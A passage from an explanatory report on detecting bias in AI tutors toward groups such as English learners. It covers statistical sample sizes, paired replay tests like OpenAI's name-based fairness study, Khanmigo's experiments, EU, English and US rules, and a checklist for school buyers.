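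Looking for stereotypes requires a different calculation, because one clear example proves that they occur. If a fraction *r* of transcripts contains a stereotype, the chance that *n* random transcripts contain none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For *r* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%, so the rate could still be 1% even if a reader finds no stereotype in 300 transcripts. As a rule of thumb, when a reader finds none in *n* transcripts, the highest plausible rate is 3 ÷ *n*.

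If the school reads 40 of its English learners' transcripts and finds no stereotypes, it can rule out only rates above about 7%. These limits also assume that the reader never misses a stereotype. If the reader notices only half of them, the rate could still be 2% when the reader finds none in 300 transcripts.

### Why live comparisons mislead

Even with enough data, a gap between groups in live use may have nothing to do with how the tutor responds to identity. In this invented example, the tutor treats every request the same way, whoever sends it:

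| Request | Share of English learners' requests | Share of other students' requests | How often the tutor asks for a missing reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is my grammar OK?" | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| "Is this good?" | 40% | 70% | 70% |

The tutor asks English learners for a reason in 40% of replies (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70%) and other students in 55%. The 15-point gap comes entirely from differences in what the two groups asked. Such differences can also hide a real bias, if the group that the tutor treats worse sends more of the requests that tend to prompt good questions.

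Students differ in how they use a tutor. In the six US school districts that Weatherholtz and colleagues studied, the share of passive conversations ranged from 58% to 74.5%. Among 4,847 longer conversations, Khanmigo gave away the final answer in 20% of the passive ones, 13% of the active ones and 6% of the constructive ones. A group of students who write "idk" and "yes" more often would therefore probably get more answers, even from a tutor with no information about who they are.

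It is safer to match conversations on things the tutor can't have influenced, such as the assignment and the student's results before she started using it. A tutor that gives away answers can make students passive. If it did this mainly to English learners, comparing passive conversations only with other passive ones would hide part of the bias. Matching on what students ask for has the same problem. After months of grammar corrections, Lucía may ask about grammar because that is what she expects the tutor to help with.

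Weatherholtz and colleagues avoided many such problems by comparing each student with herself. They found that students were 4–5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right after an active conversation than after a passive one. This method removes every stable difference between students, including their group, so it can't measure a gap between groups. But it could work when a student's label changes. If the school reclassifies Lucía as fluent in English, or the developer deletes the field, an auditor can compare the tutor's replies just before and just after. Her writing won't have changed much in a few days, so a sudden drop in grammar corrections would suggest that the label caused it.

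### Replaying real prompts

Replay gives more direct evidence. It is a paired test on real student prompts, so differences in what groups ask can't explain a gap.

Replay also helps with small groups such as English learners, because the developer can add the group's label to any student's prompt. About 1,500 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point gap even when about half the pairs of replies differ by chance, according to the formula for paired tests given earlier. Some of the prompts should still come from actual English learners, since the tutor may react to the label differently when the student's writing fits it.

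The largest published replay is in OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats, mostly because its memory feature had stored one. The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts that paying users had sent to start chats in late 2023 and early January 2024. They sorted most of them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or solving a maths problem, and had six models answer them as if the user had a typically male or female name. They also compared names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans.

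GPT-4o then read each pair of replies and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. In early trials, the researchers told it which reply had gone to whom, and it called nearly every difference harmful, often even after they swapped the names. They later hid the names, so it had to work out which reply fitted the stereotype.

Chance can produce a pair that looks stereotyped. In one real prompt, "ECE" could refer to education or engineering. If ChatGPT chose between the two by coin toss for every user, a quarter of the pairs would have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter would have the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero for a coin toss.

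On a random sample of prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when it wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes in the expected direction, so most of the stereotypes it produced weren't due to chance. The accuracy and overall quality of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race.

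The way the name reached the model also mattered. Rates for GPT-4o mini were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that the user writes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT presents the profile to the model with a warning that it is "not relevant to 99% of requests". A tutor's developer should therefore replay prompts through the tutor's real software rather than a simplified copy.

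Testing a general chatbot with names is milder than testing a tutor with labels, and the main score measures stereotypes, not withheld criticism. The researchers also looked for broader differences by having GPT-4o suggest patterns and then check them across thousands of pairs. It judged the reply to the female name to be in simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This method could find a disparity that nobody had thought to look for. But GPT-4o's judgements of simple language correlated only moderately with people's (0.48), and the researchers treat this part as a proof of concept.

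The judge was much better at recognising gender stereotypes. Its ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and only 0.34 for Hispanic names, so it could easily miss a stereotype about Lucía. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other companies did not agree with people substantially better, but Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 for Hispanic names, twice GPT-4o's figure. The samples were small (about 50 pairs for gender), so a developer should check several judges on each group before choosing one.

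OpenAI has since turned the study into a standard test for new models. Each conversation opens with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", followed by a request like "Write a fairytale", and GPT-4o again rates the differences between replies to male and female names. OpenAI chose the test's more than 600 prompts because GPT-4o mini often gave biased replies to them, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. In the system card for GPT-5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI states that the model did about as well as GPT-5.1 and didn't differ clearly from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI charts the results without interpreting them.

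The lack of change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 could mean that little bias was left to remove, or that progress has stalled. The test isn't well suited to telling which. Its prompts target the weaknesses of an older model, so it could miss new ones, and dividing by ten assumes that the prompts are still ten times harder than normal use for every later model. For a school, the greater limitation is that the test covers only gender stereotypes. It can't show whether a tutor built on GPT-5.6 asks English learners for reasons less often than it asks other students.

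### What happens after the reply

Replay usually stops after one reply, because the student's next message responded to the tutor's original reply, not the new one. Suppose the tutor asks Emily for a reason, she gives a good one, and they discuss her argument for ten minutes. It asks Lucía to fix two verb endings, and she does so and logs off. Replay can detect the difference between the tutor's first replies, but not that only Emily got a longer discussion.

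When a developer replays a later message with and without the label, both versions contain the tutor's earlier replies, which the real label may have influenced. If the tutor has already given Lucía nine grammar corrections, it may give a tenth even if the developer removes the label. The two replies will then look alike, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the label has no effect. Replaying the first message avoids this problem, so a developer should report results for first and later messages separately.

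Replay also can't detect how the tutor reacts to the student's writing, because the student's messages are the same in both versions. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limit for writing style and choice of topic. If the tutor gives worse help to students who write in a dialect, only a live comparison or a test with rewritten messages could reveal it.

A developer therefore needs both live comparison and replay. If both show a gap in the same direction, the tutor is probably reacting to the label. If only the live comparison shows one, the cause could be the students' requests or the tutor's response to their writing. Someone should read matched conversations to find out which. A gap that appears only in replay still needs fixing, because something in live use may be hiding it for now.

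### Missing group data

Replay requires no information about any real student's group, so it is the best option for a company that has none. In OpenAI's study, the researchers chose names as cues and didn't try to guess who had written the prompts. A name typical of Hispanic women is a reasonable cue, even though many Hispanic women have other names. Names are much less reliable for deciding which real students are Hispanic, as explained earlier, and Eloundou and colleagues also warn that names don't reliably reveal a person's group.

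The school district is the best source of student data for live comparisons. Weatherholtz and colleagues combined Khan Academy's data with administrative data from six districts, so such links are feasible, although they report results by district and not by demographic group. District records have gaps too, and a blank field doesn't mean "no". Suppose the tutor asks for a reason in 50% of replies to English learners and 60% of replies to everyone else. If one in five students without the label is really an English learner, the figure for students without the label will be 58%, and the gap will look like 8 points instead of 10. Students whose status is unknown should form a separate group in the results. If the tutor treats them differently from both other groups, the gaps in the records probably aren't random.

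### Reading children's conversations

All of this monitoring requires people or software to read what children have written, and students tell tutors things unrelated to schoolwork. Rori's team wrote a procedure for handling reports of sexual abuse or suicidal thoughts, though none had arrived by the time of the study. Any company that samples transcripts needs such a procedure, because the people reading them will sometimes be the first adults to learn that a child is in danger.

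OpenAI's study shows one way to limit how much people read of users' private chats. The researchers removed personal details from the chats and had GPT-4o analyse them. People saw only totals and short general descriptions, such as "uses simpler language", which the researchers reviewed before publication. Human raters judged example chats from two public collections instead.

This protects users, but it has drawbacks. The researchers checked the judge against people only on public chats, and the judge may make different mistakes on private ones. Outsiders can't repeat the study with the same data. Removing personal details may also remove the cue that caused a biased reply, such as a mention of a grandmother's radio show. A child's message still goes to another model, which may belong to another company.

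The sample sizes above also reduce students' privacy, since ruling out a stereotype rate of 1% means reading 300 children's conversations, and 0.1% means 3,000. A tutoring company can limit this by having people read only the conversations the judge flags and a small random sample of the rest, and by deleting the copies after scoring. It should also tell students and parents that people may read the conversations. Some students will then write less freely, and those who already expect to be judged may hold back the most.

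## What developers do now, and what laws and buyers require

Khan Academy already collects much of the data needed to monitor its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for bias. Parents, teachers and school administrators can see a child's chat history, and Khan Academy tells children so. When its moderation system flags a message, it emails an adult connected to the child's account. The company also reviews feedback from students, and it limits daily use because long sessions are more likely to go wrong. None of these measures compares the feedback Khanmigo gives a student named Lucía with the feedback it gives one named Emily.

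### Khanmigo's risk ratings and experiments

Khan Academy bases its planning on nine principles, one of which is to avoid discrimination between groups of learners. For each new feature, staff list the ways it could fall short of a principle and rate the likelihood and impact of each as low, medium or high. They then add safeguards against the most serious risks. In the company's worked example, inappropriate or harmful use, staff rated both likelihood and impact as high before the launch in 2023. They expected moderation, alerts and visible transcripts to lower the risk to medium, and the company reports that they did. It gives no rating, safeguard or result for unfair treatment of a group.

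Alerts let staff check their estimate of how often students misuse the tutor, but a "low" rating for bias would remain a guess until someone compared the tutor's responses across student groups.

Khan Academy's experiments are more rigorous. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it ran about 20 tests covering more than 15 million tutoring threads, each comparing a changed version of Khanmigo with the existing one. It tracked how long students waited, whether they got the next problem right without help, and whether an automatic scorer rated the conversation as passive, active or constructive. It also checked for maths errors and answers given away too early. A change goes live if it has more than a 95% chance of beating the old version and does no harm on the other measures.

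One of these changes gave Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers, which improved results on the next problem by 3.4%. The summary passes the first check in the rule for sorting differences because it describes the student's own work.

However, the company reports its results for all users together. If 5% of the threads came from English learners, and the summary improved everyone else's results by 4% but worsened theirs by 8%, the average gain would be 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 8 = 3.4%, the same as the published figure. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average can't rule it out.

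Khan Academy probably has enough data to check for an effect on English learners. The experiment covered 608,000 threads, so under the same assumption each version would have had about 15,000 from English learners. Even if every student contributed five fairly similar threads (ρ = 0.2), it could detect an effect of about two percentage points. Khan Academy would need group data from school districts, which its researchers have already linked to Khanmigo conversations in six districts. Because students are assigned to versions at random, differences in what the groups ask wouldn't distort the result.

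Such a comparison would show whether a change helps one group less than another, but finding out whether the tutor was already treating that group worse requires a replay with different labels.

Neither the two posts nor the help page compares groups of students or gives results by group. Khan Academy has announced a full paper on the experiments, which may do so. It also says that it has a detailed monitoring and evaluation plan, but the help page doesn't set out the plan. In a review from August 2024, Common Sense Media's *Khanmigo*, testers occasionally found gender stereotypes in the tutor's replies, and the reviewers noted that Khan Academy published no transparency reports. (Khan Academy is a distribution partner of Common Sense Media, which says that partners don't influence its ratings.)

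### Other developers

Carnegie Learning has disclosed more about bias, through the audit of LiveHint AI described earlier. In its account for Digital Promise, the company also says that it filters toxic language and connects the tutor to UpGrade, its platform for randomised experiments. UpGrade lets the company measure how a new model or prompt affects students' performance, but the account includes no results by group.

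There is much less public information about the other products. The paired tests described earlier covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not the study modes these companies offer students.

| Product | Disclosed | Claimed | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Measures, decision rule and average results of experiments | A commitment to equity and a monitoring plan | Whether staff compare groups, and what they find |
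| LiveHint AI | A bias test with simulated students | Continued checks of new models | How large the differences were, and whether real students get them |
| MagicSchool | Advice to teachers not to enter names | An "unbiased" assistant and work on detecting bias | Which tests the company has run, and their results |
| ChatGPT's study mode | Gender stereotype results for OpenAI's general models | Instructions written with teachers | Results for study mode itself, and for labels such as "English learner" |
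| Google's and Anthropic's study modes | No paired test among those described here | – | Results for any group |

An empty cell leaves a school with no test results to rely on. It isn't evidence of bias, and the company may have done careful tests that it keeps private.

### When a tutor is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list of these, which includes systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes, even when the outcomes are used to "steer the learning process". Taken literally, this could cover almost any tutor that chooses the next exercise based on the student's last answer.

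The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the list much more narrowly. Under the draft, evaluation is high-risk only if it contributes to a grade, a qualification or another decision about the student's path. Ordinary feedback during learning doesn't count. A separate entry covers systems that assess which level of education a student should get. For Lucía, this would mean:

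| What the system does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Comments on her letter | No |
| Gives her easier exercises after mistakes | No |
| Helps her at home, by her own choice and without a recognised certificate | No |
| Sends her teacher marks that count towards her term grade | Yes |
| Recommends a beginner or advanced class to the school | Yes |

The boundary of the high-risk category is unclear in places. The category includes determining the right level of "training module" for a student to take next, but not adjusting the difficulty of material, and many tutors do something in between.

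The draft gives a learning companion for students with autism, dyslexia or ADHD as one example of a system that isn't high-risk. Such a product has to use information about a student's disability, and a disability label caused some of the largest shifts in the essay feedback experiment by Tan and colleagues. A tutor can therefore have a considerable risk of bias even if the law doesn't classify it as high-risk.

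The guidelines aren't binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, although national authorities will probably follow the Commission's. The compliance company Secure Privacy expects a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that developers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 72 of the AI Act also requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. The Act doesn't prescribe a paired test or set a maximum gap between groups.

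These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 regulation moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One reason was that developers lacked technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### A new permission to use group data

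Another part of the regulation already applies and also covers ordinary tutors. It allows developers and schools to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, they must show that other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data, for example with pseudonyms, prevent other parties from accessing it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

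A developer who can find the bias by replaying prompts with invented labels would therefore have trouble justifying the use of real students' ethnicity. But replay can't detect how a tutor responds to a student's own dialect, so using ethnicity data to compare live sessions may still be justified. The ban on access by other parties could make it harder to bring in outside auditors or to pool records from several schools, which is necessary when groups are small.

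For an ordinary tutor, Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias. A company that never compares groups complies with it.

### England and the United States

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, apply to products for schools and colleges whether or not they affect grades. Several of them bear on bias:

- Developers should test with a diverse and realistic range of users, and test new versions and models before release.
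- Products should log prompts and responses, and report how often students get the system to do their thinking for them.
- Tutors should start with hints and show a full solution only after a real attempt.
- Products should avoid flattery, and remember what students say only if it supports learning or monitoring needs it.
- Suppliers should back their claims with robust, transparent evidence.

The last two would probably rule out storing Lucía's remark about the radio show and selling a tutor as "unbiased" without a test. But no standard calls for comparing groups of students. A developer could test with students from twenty backgrounds, find that the tutor works acceptably for each, and never notice that it asks students from some of them for reasons less often.

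A company that already reports how much thinking students hand over to the tutor would need little extra data to compare those figures across groups, such as students with and without a disability.

It is also unclear how binding the standards are. In *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament (Bailey, 2026), the minister describes safeguards that developers "must meet", but the standards themselves mostly use "should" and "we expect". The law behind them is firmer. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by services, and schools must consider how to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions, which would include choosing an AI tutor.

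In the US, federal civil rights law prohibits schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, national origin, sex or disability. These duties still apply when a school uses software it bought, but the laws predate AI tutors and don't specify a test for them. A statistical gap in feedback can also arise without anyone intending it, so finding one doesn't prove that a school intended to discriminate.

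State laws on AI mostly address dangers other than bias. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, gives several examples. California requires chatbots to tell children that they are talking to AI and to remind them to take breaks, and New York requires chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. In Oklahoma schools, an educator must review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom, and AI can't be the main basis for a grade or for holding a student back.

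Oklahoma's rule could stop a stereotyped worksheet. It is less suited to a live tutor, since no teacher can approve every reply.

### What a certificate covers

Digital Promise, a US education non-profit, launched its Responsibly Designed AI certification in April 2025 to help districts choose products. It covers privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and user control. Carnegie Learning says the certification also requires developers to make clear to students when they will be using generative AI.

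Certified companies have described very different kinds of evidence on fairness. Carnegie Learning described its test with outside researchers. In Digital Promise's *3 Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in EdTech* (2025), the developer of the Cleo assistant describes scenarios with diverse learners and filters on the model's input and output. Scenario testing might include paired tests, but filters can't detect a question the tutor didn't ask. A buyer should ask what fairness evidence the developer submitted, which groups it covered, and which version of the product the certifier examined.

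### A bias test before any contract

In September 2026 Shauna Knox, who formerly worked at the US Department of Education, proposed a stricter rule in The Hechinger Report, under which no AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children could win a school contract until it had passed a bias test. Districts would add the test to the privacy check that most already run. An evaluator would submit nearly identical student work with different names and different signs of background and dialect, then compare the responses. The evaluator would also check which stereotypes the tool repeats and whose history it tells in full. A tool that failed either part would be ineligible.

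The proposal schedules the test before a school signs a contract, when the school has the most influence. It also covers disparities, which the laws above largely leave developers to address voluntarily. But varying names and dialect isn't enough for a tutor connected to school records. The test should also vary labels such as "English learner", which changed essay feedback more than names did.

Knox's evidence is uneven. The behaviour plans for students with Black- and white-coded names support paired testing. Her other example is an AI marker that, like human markers before it, gave lower scores to essays by Black students than to essays by Asian students. The two groups wrote different essays, so the gap alone doesn't show that the marker would score identical work differently depending on the student's race.

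Cost is an obvious objection to testing. If a test used 1,500 essays, each with no label and with each of four labels, and collected two replies to each version, it would produce 15,000 replies and cost about $300 at an assumed two cents per reply. Checking the LLM judge would cost more. Two people spending three minutes each on 500 replies would need 50 hours in total, plus time to design the test and analyse the results. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might not, and repeating the work for every district would be wasteful. A shared evaluator, paid by states or groups of districts, would remove most of the duplication.

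**Gaming** is harder to prevent. A developer who knows the essays can adjust the prompt until the tutor passes on those essays but not on others. The evaluator should keep the essays secret and replace them regularly. It should also set a minimum quality for every group, so that developers can't equalize groups by lowering quality for some. Finally, it should limit retakes and publish every attempt. If a biased tutor has a 30% chance of passing one test by luck, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five (1 − 0.7⁵).

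The evaluator also has to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and correct for the number of comparisons, so that a fair tutor doesn't fail by chance.

The most serious problem is that test results go out of date. During the six months of experiments described above, Khan Academy switched Khanmigo's maths-checking component to a faster model, shortened its output and changed what the tutor receives about the student. By April 2026, the tutor was noticeably different from the one a test in October 2025 would have measured. A single test before purchase can exclude tools that are already biased, but it can't show how a tutor will behave throughout a three-year contract. The contract should require the supplier to repeat the test after every significant change and let the district leave if the tutor fails.

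With these changes, the proposal is workable, at least for tutors that many districts use. A state could start small suppliers with a cheaper test of one or two common tasks and require the full test as their sales grow.

### Evidence to ask for

A buyer doesn't need to wait for a law. A district can ask any supplier for the following:

1. **A complete sample request.** The supplier should show everything the model receives about an invented student, including labels, teachers' notes and stored memory.
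2. **A recent paired test of the actual product.** It should state the date, the versions of the model and prompt, the tasks, the groups and the number of pairs. A test of the underlying model alone isn't enough.
3. **Results for each group.** The buyer needs the level of useful criticism for each group as well as the gap, with a margin of error, and some pairs of replies to read. "No significant bias" means little if the test was too small to find any.
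4. **A check of the scoring.** If an LLM judge scored the replies, people should have scored a sample without seeing the labels, and the supplier should report the judge's errors separately for each group.
5. **Results from real use.** The supplier should explain where its group data comes from, how many students are in each group, and how small a gap it could detect.
6. **A record of changes.** It should list each change of model or prompt, and what happened when the supplier repeated the test.
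7. **A person responsible.** The supplier should name someone who can switch off a feature, and state how large a gap would make that person act.
8. **Permission to test.** The contract should let the district, or a researcher it chooses, run its own paired test and publish the results.

Few suppliers are likely to have all of this in 2026. The first and last items require no research by the supplier, so it has little excuse for refusing either. With a complete sample request, a district can see whether its students' labels reach the model. With permission to test, it can remove personal details from about 380 past essays and submit them with and without the "English learner" field. Teachers who can't see the field can then count how often the tutor asks for a missing reason. This would give the district a good chance of finding a gap of ten percentage points before students start using the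 tutor.
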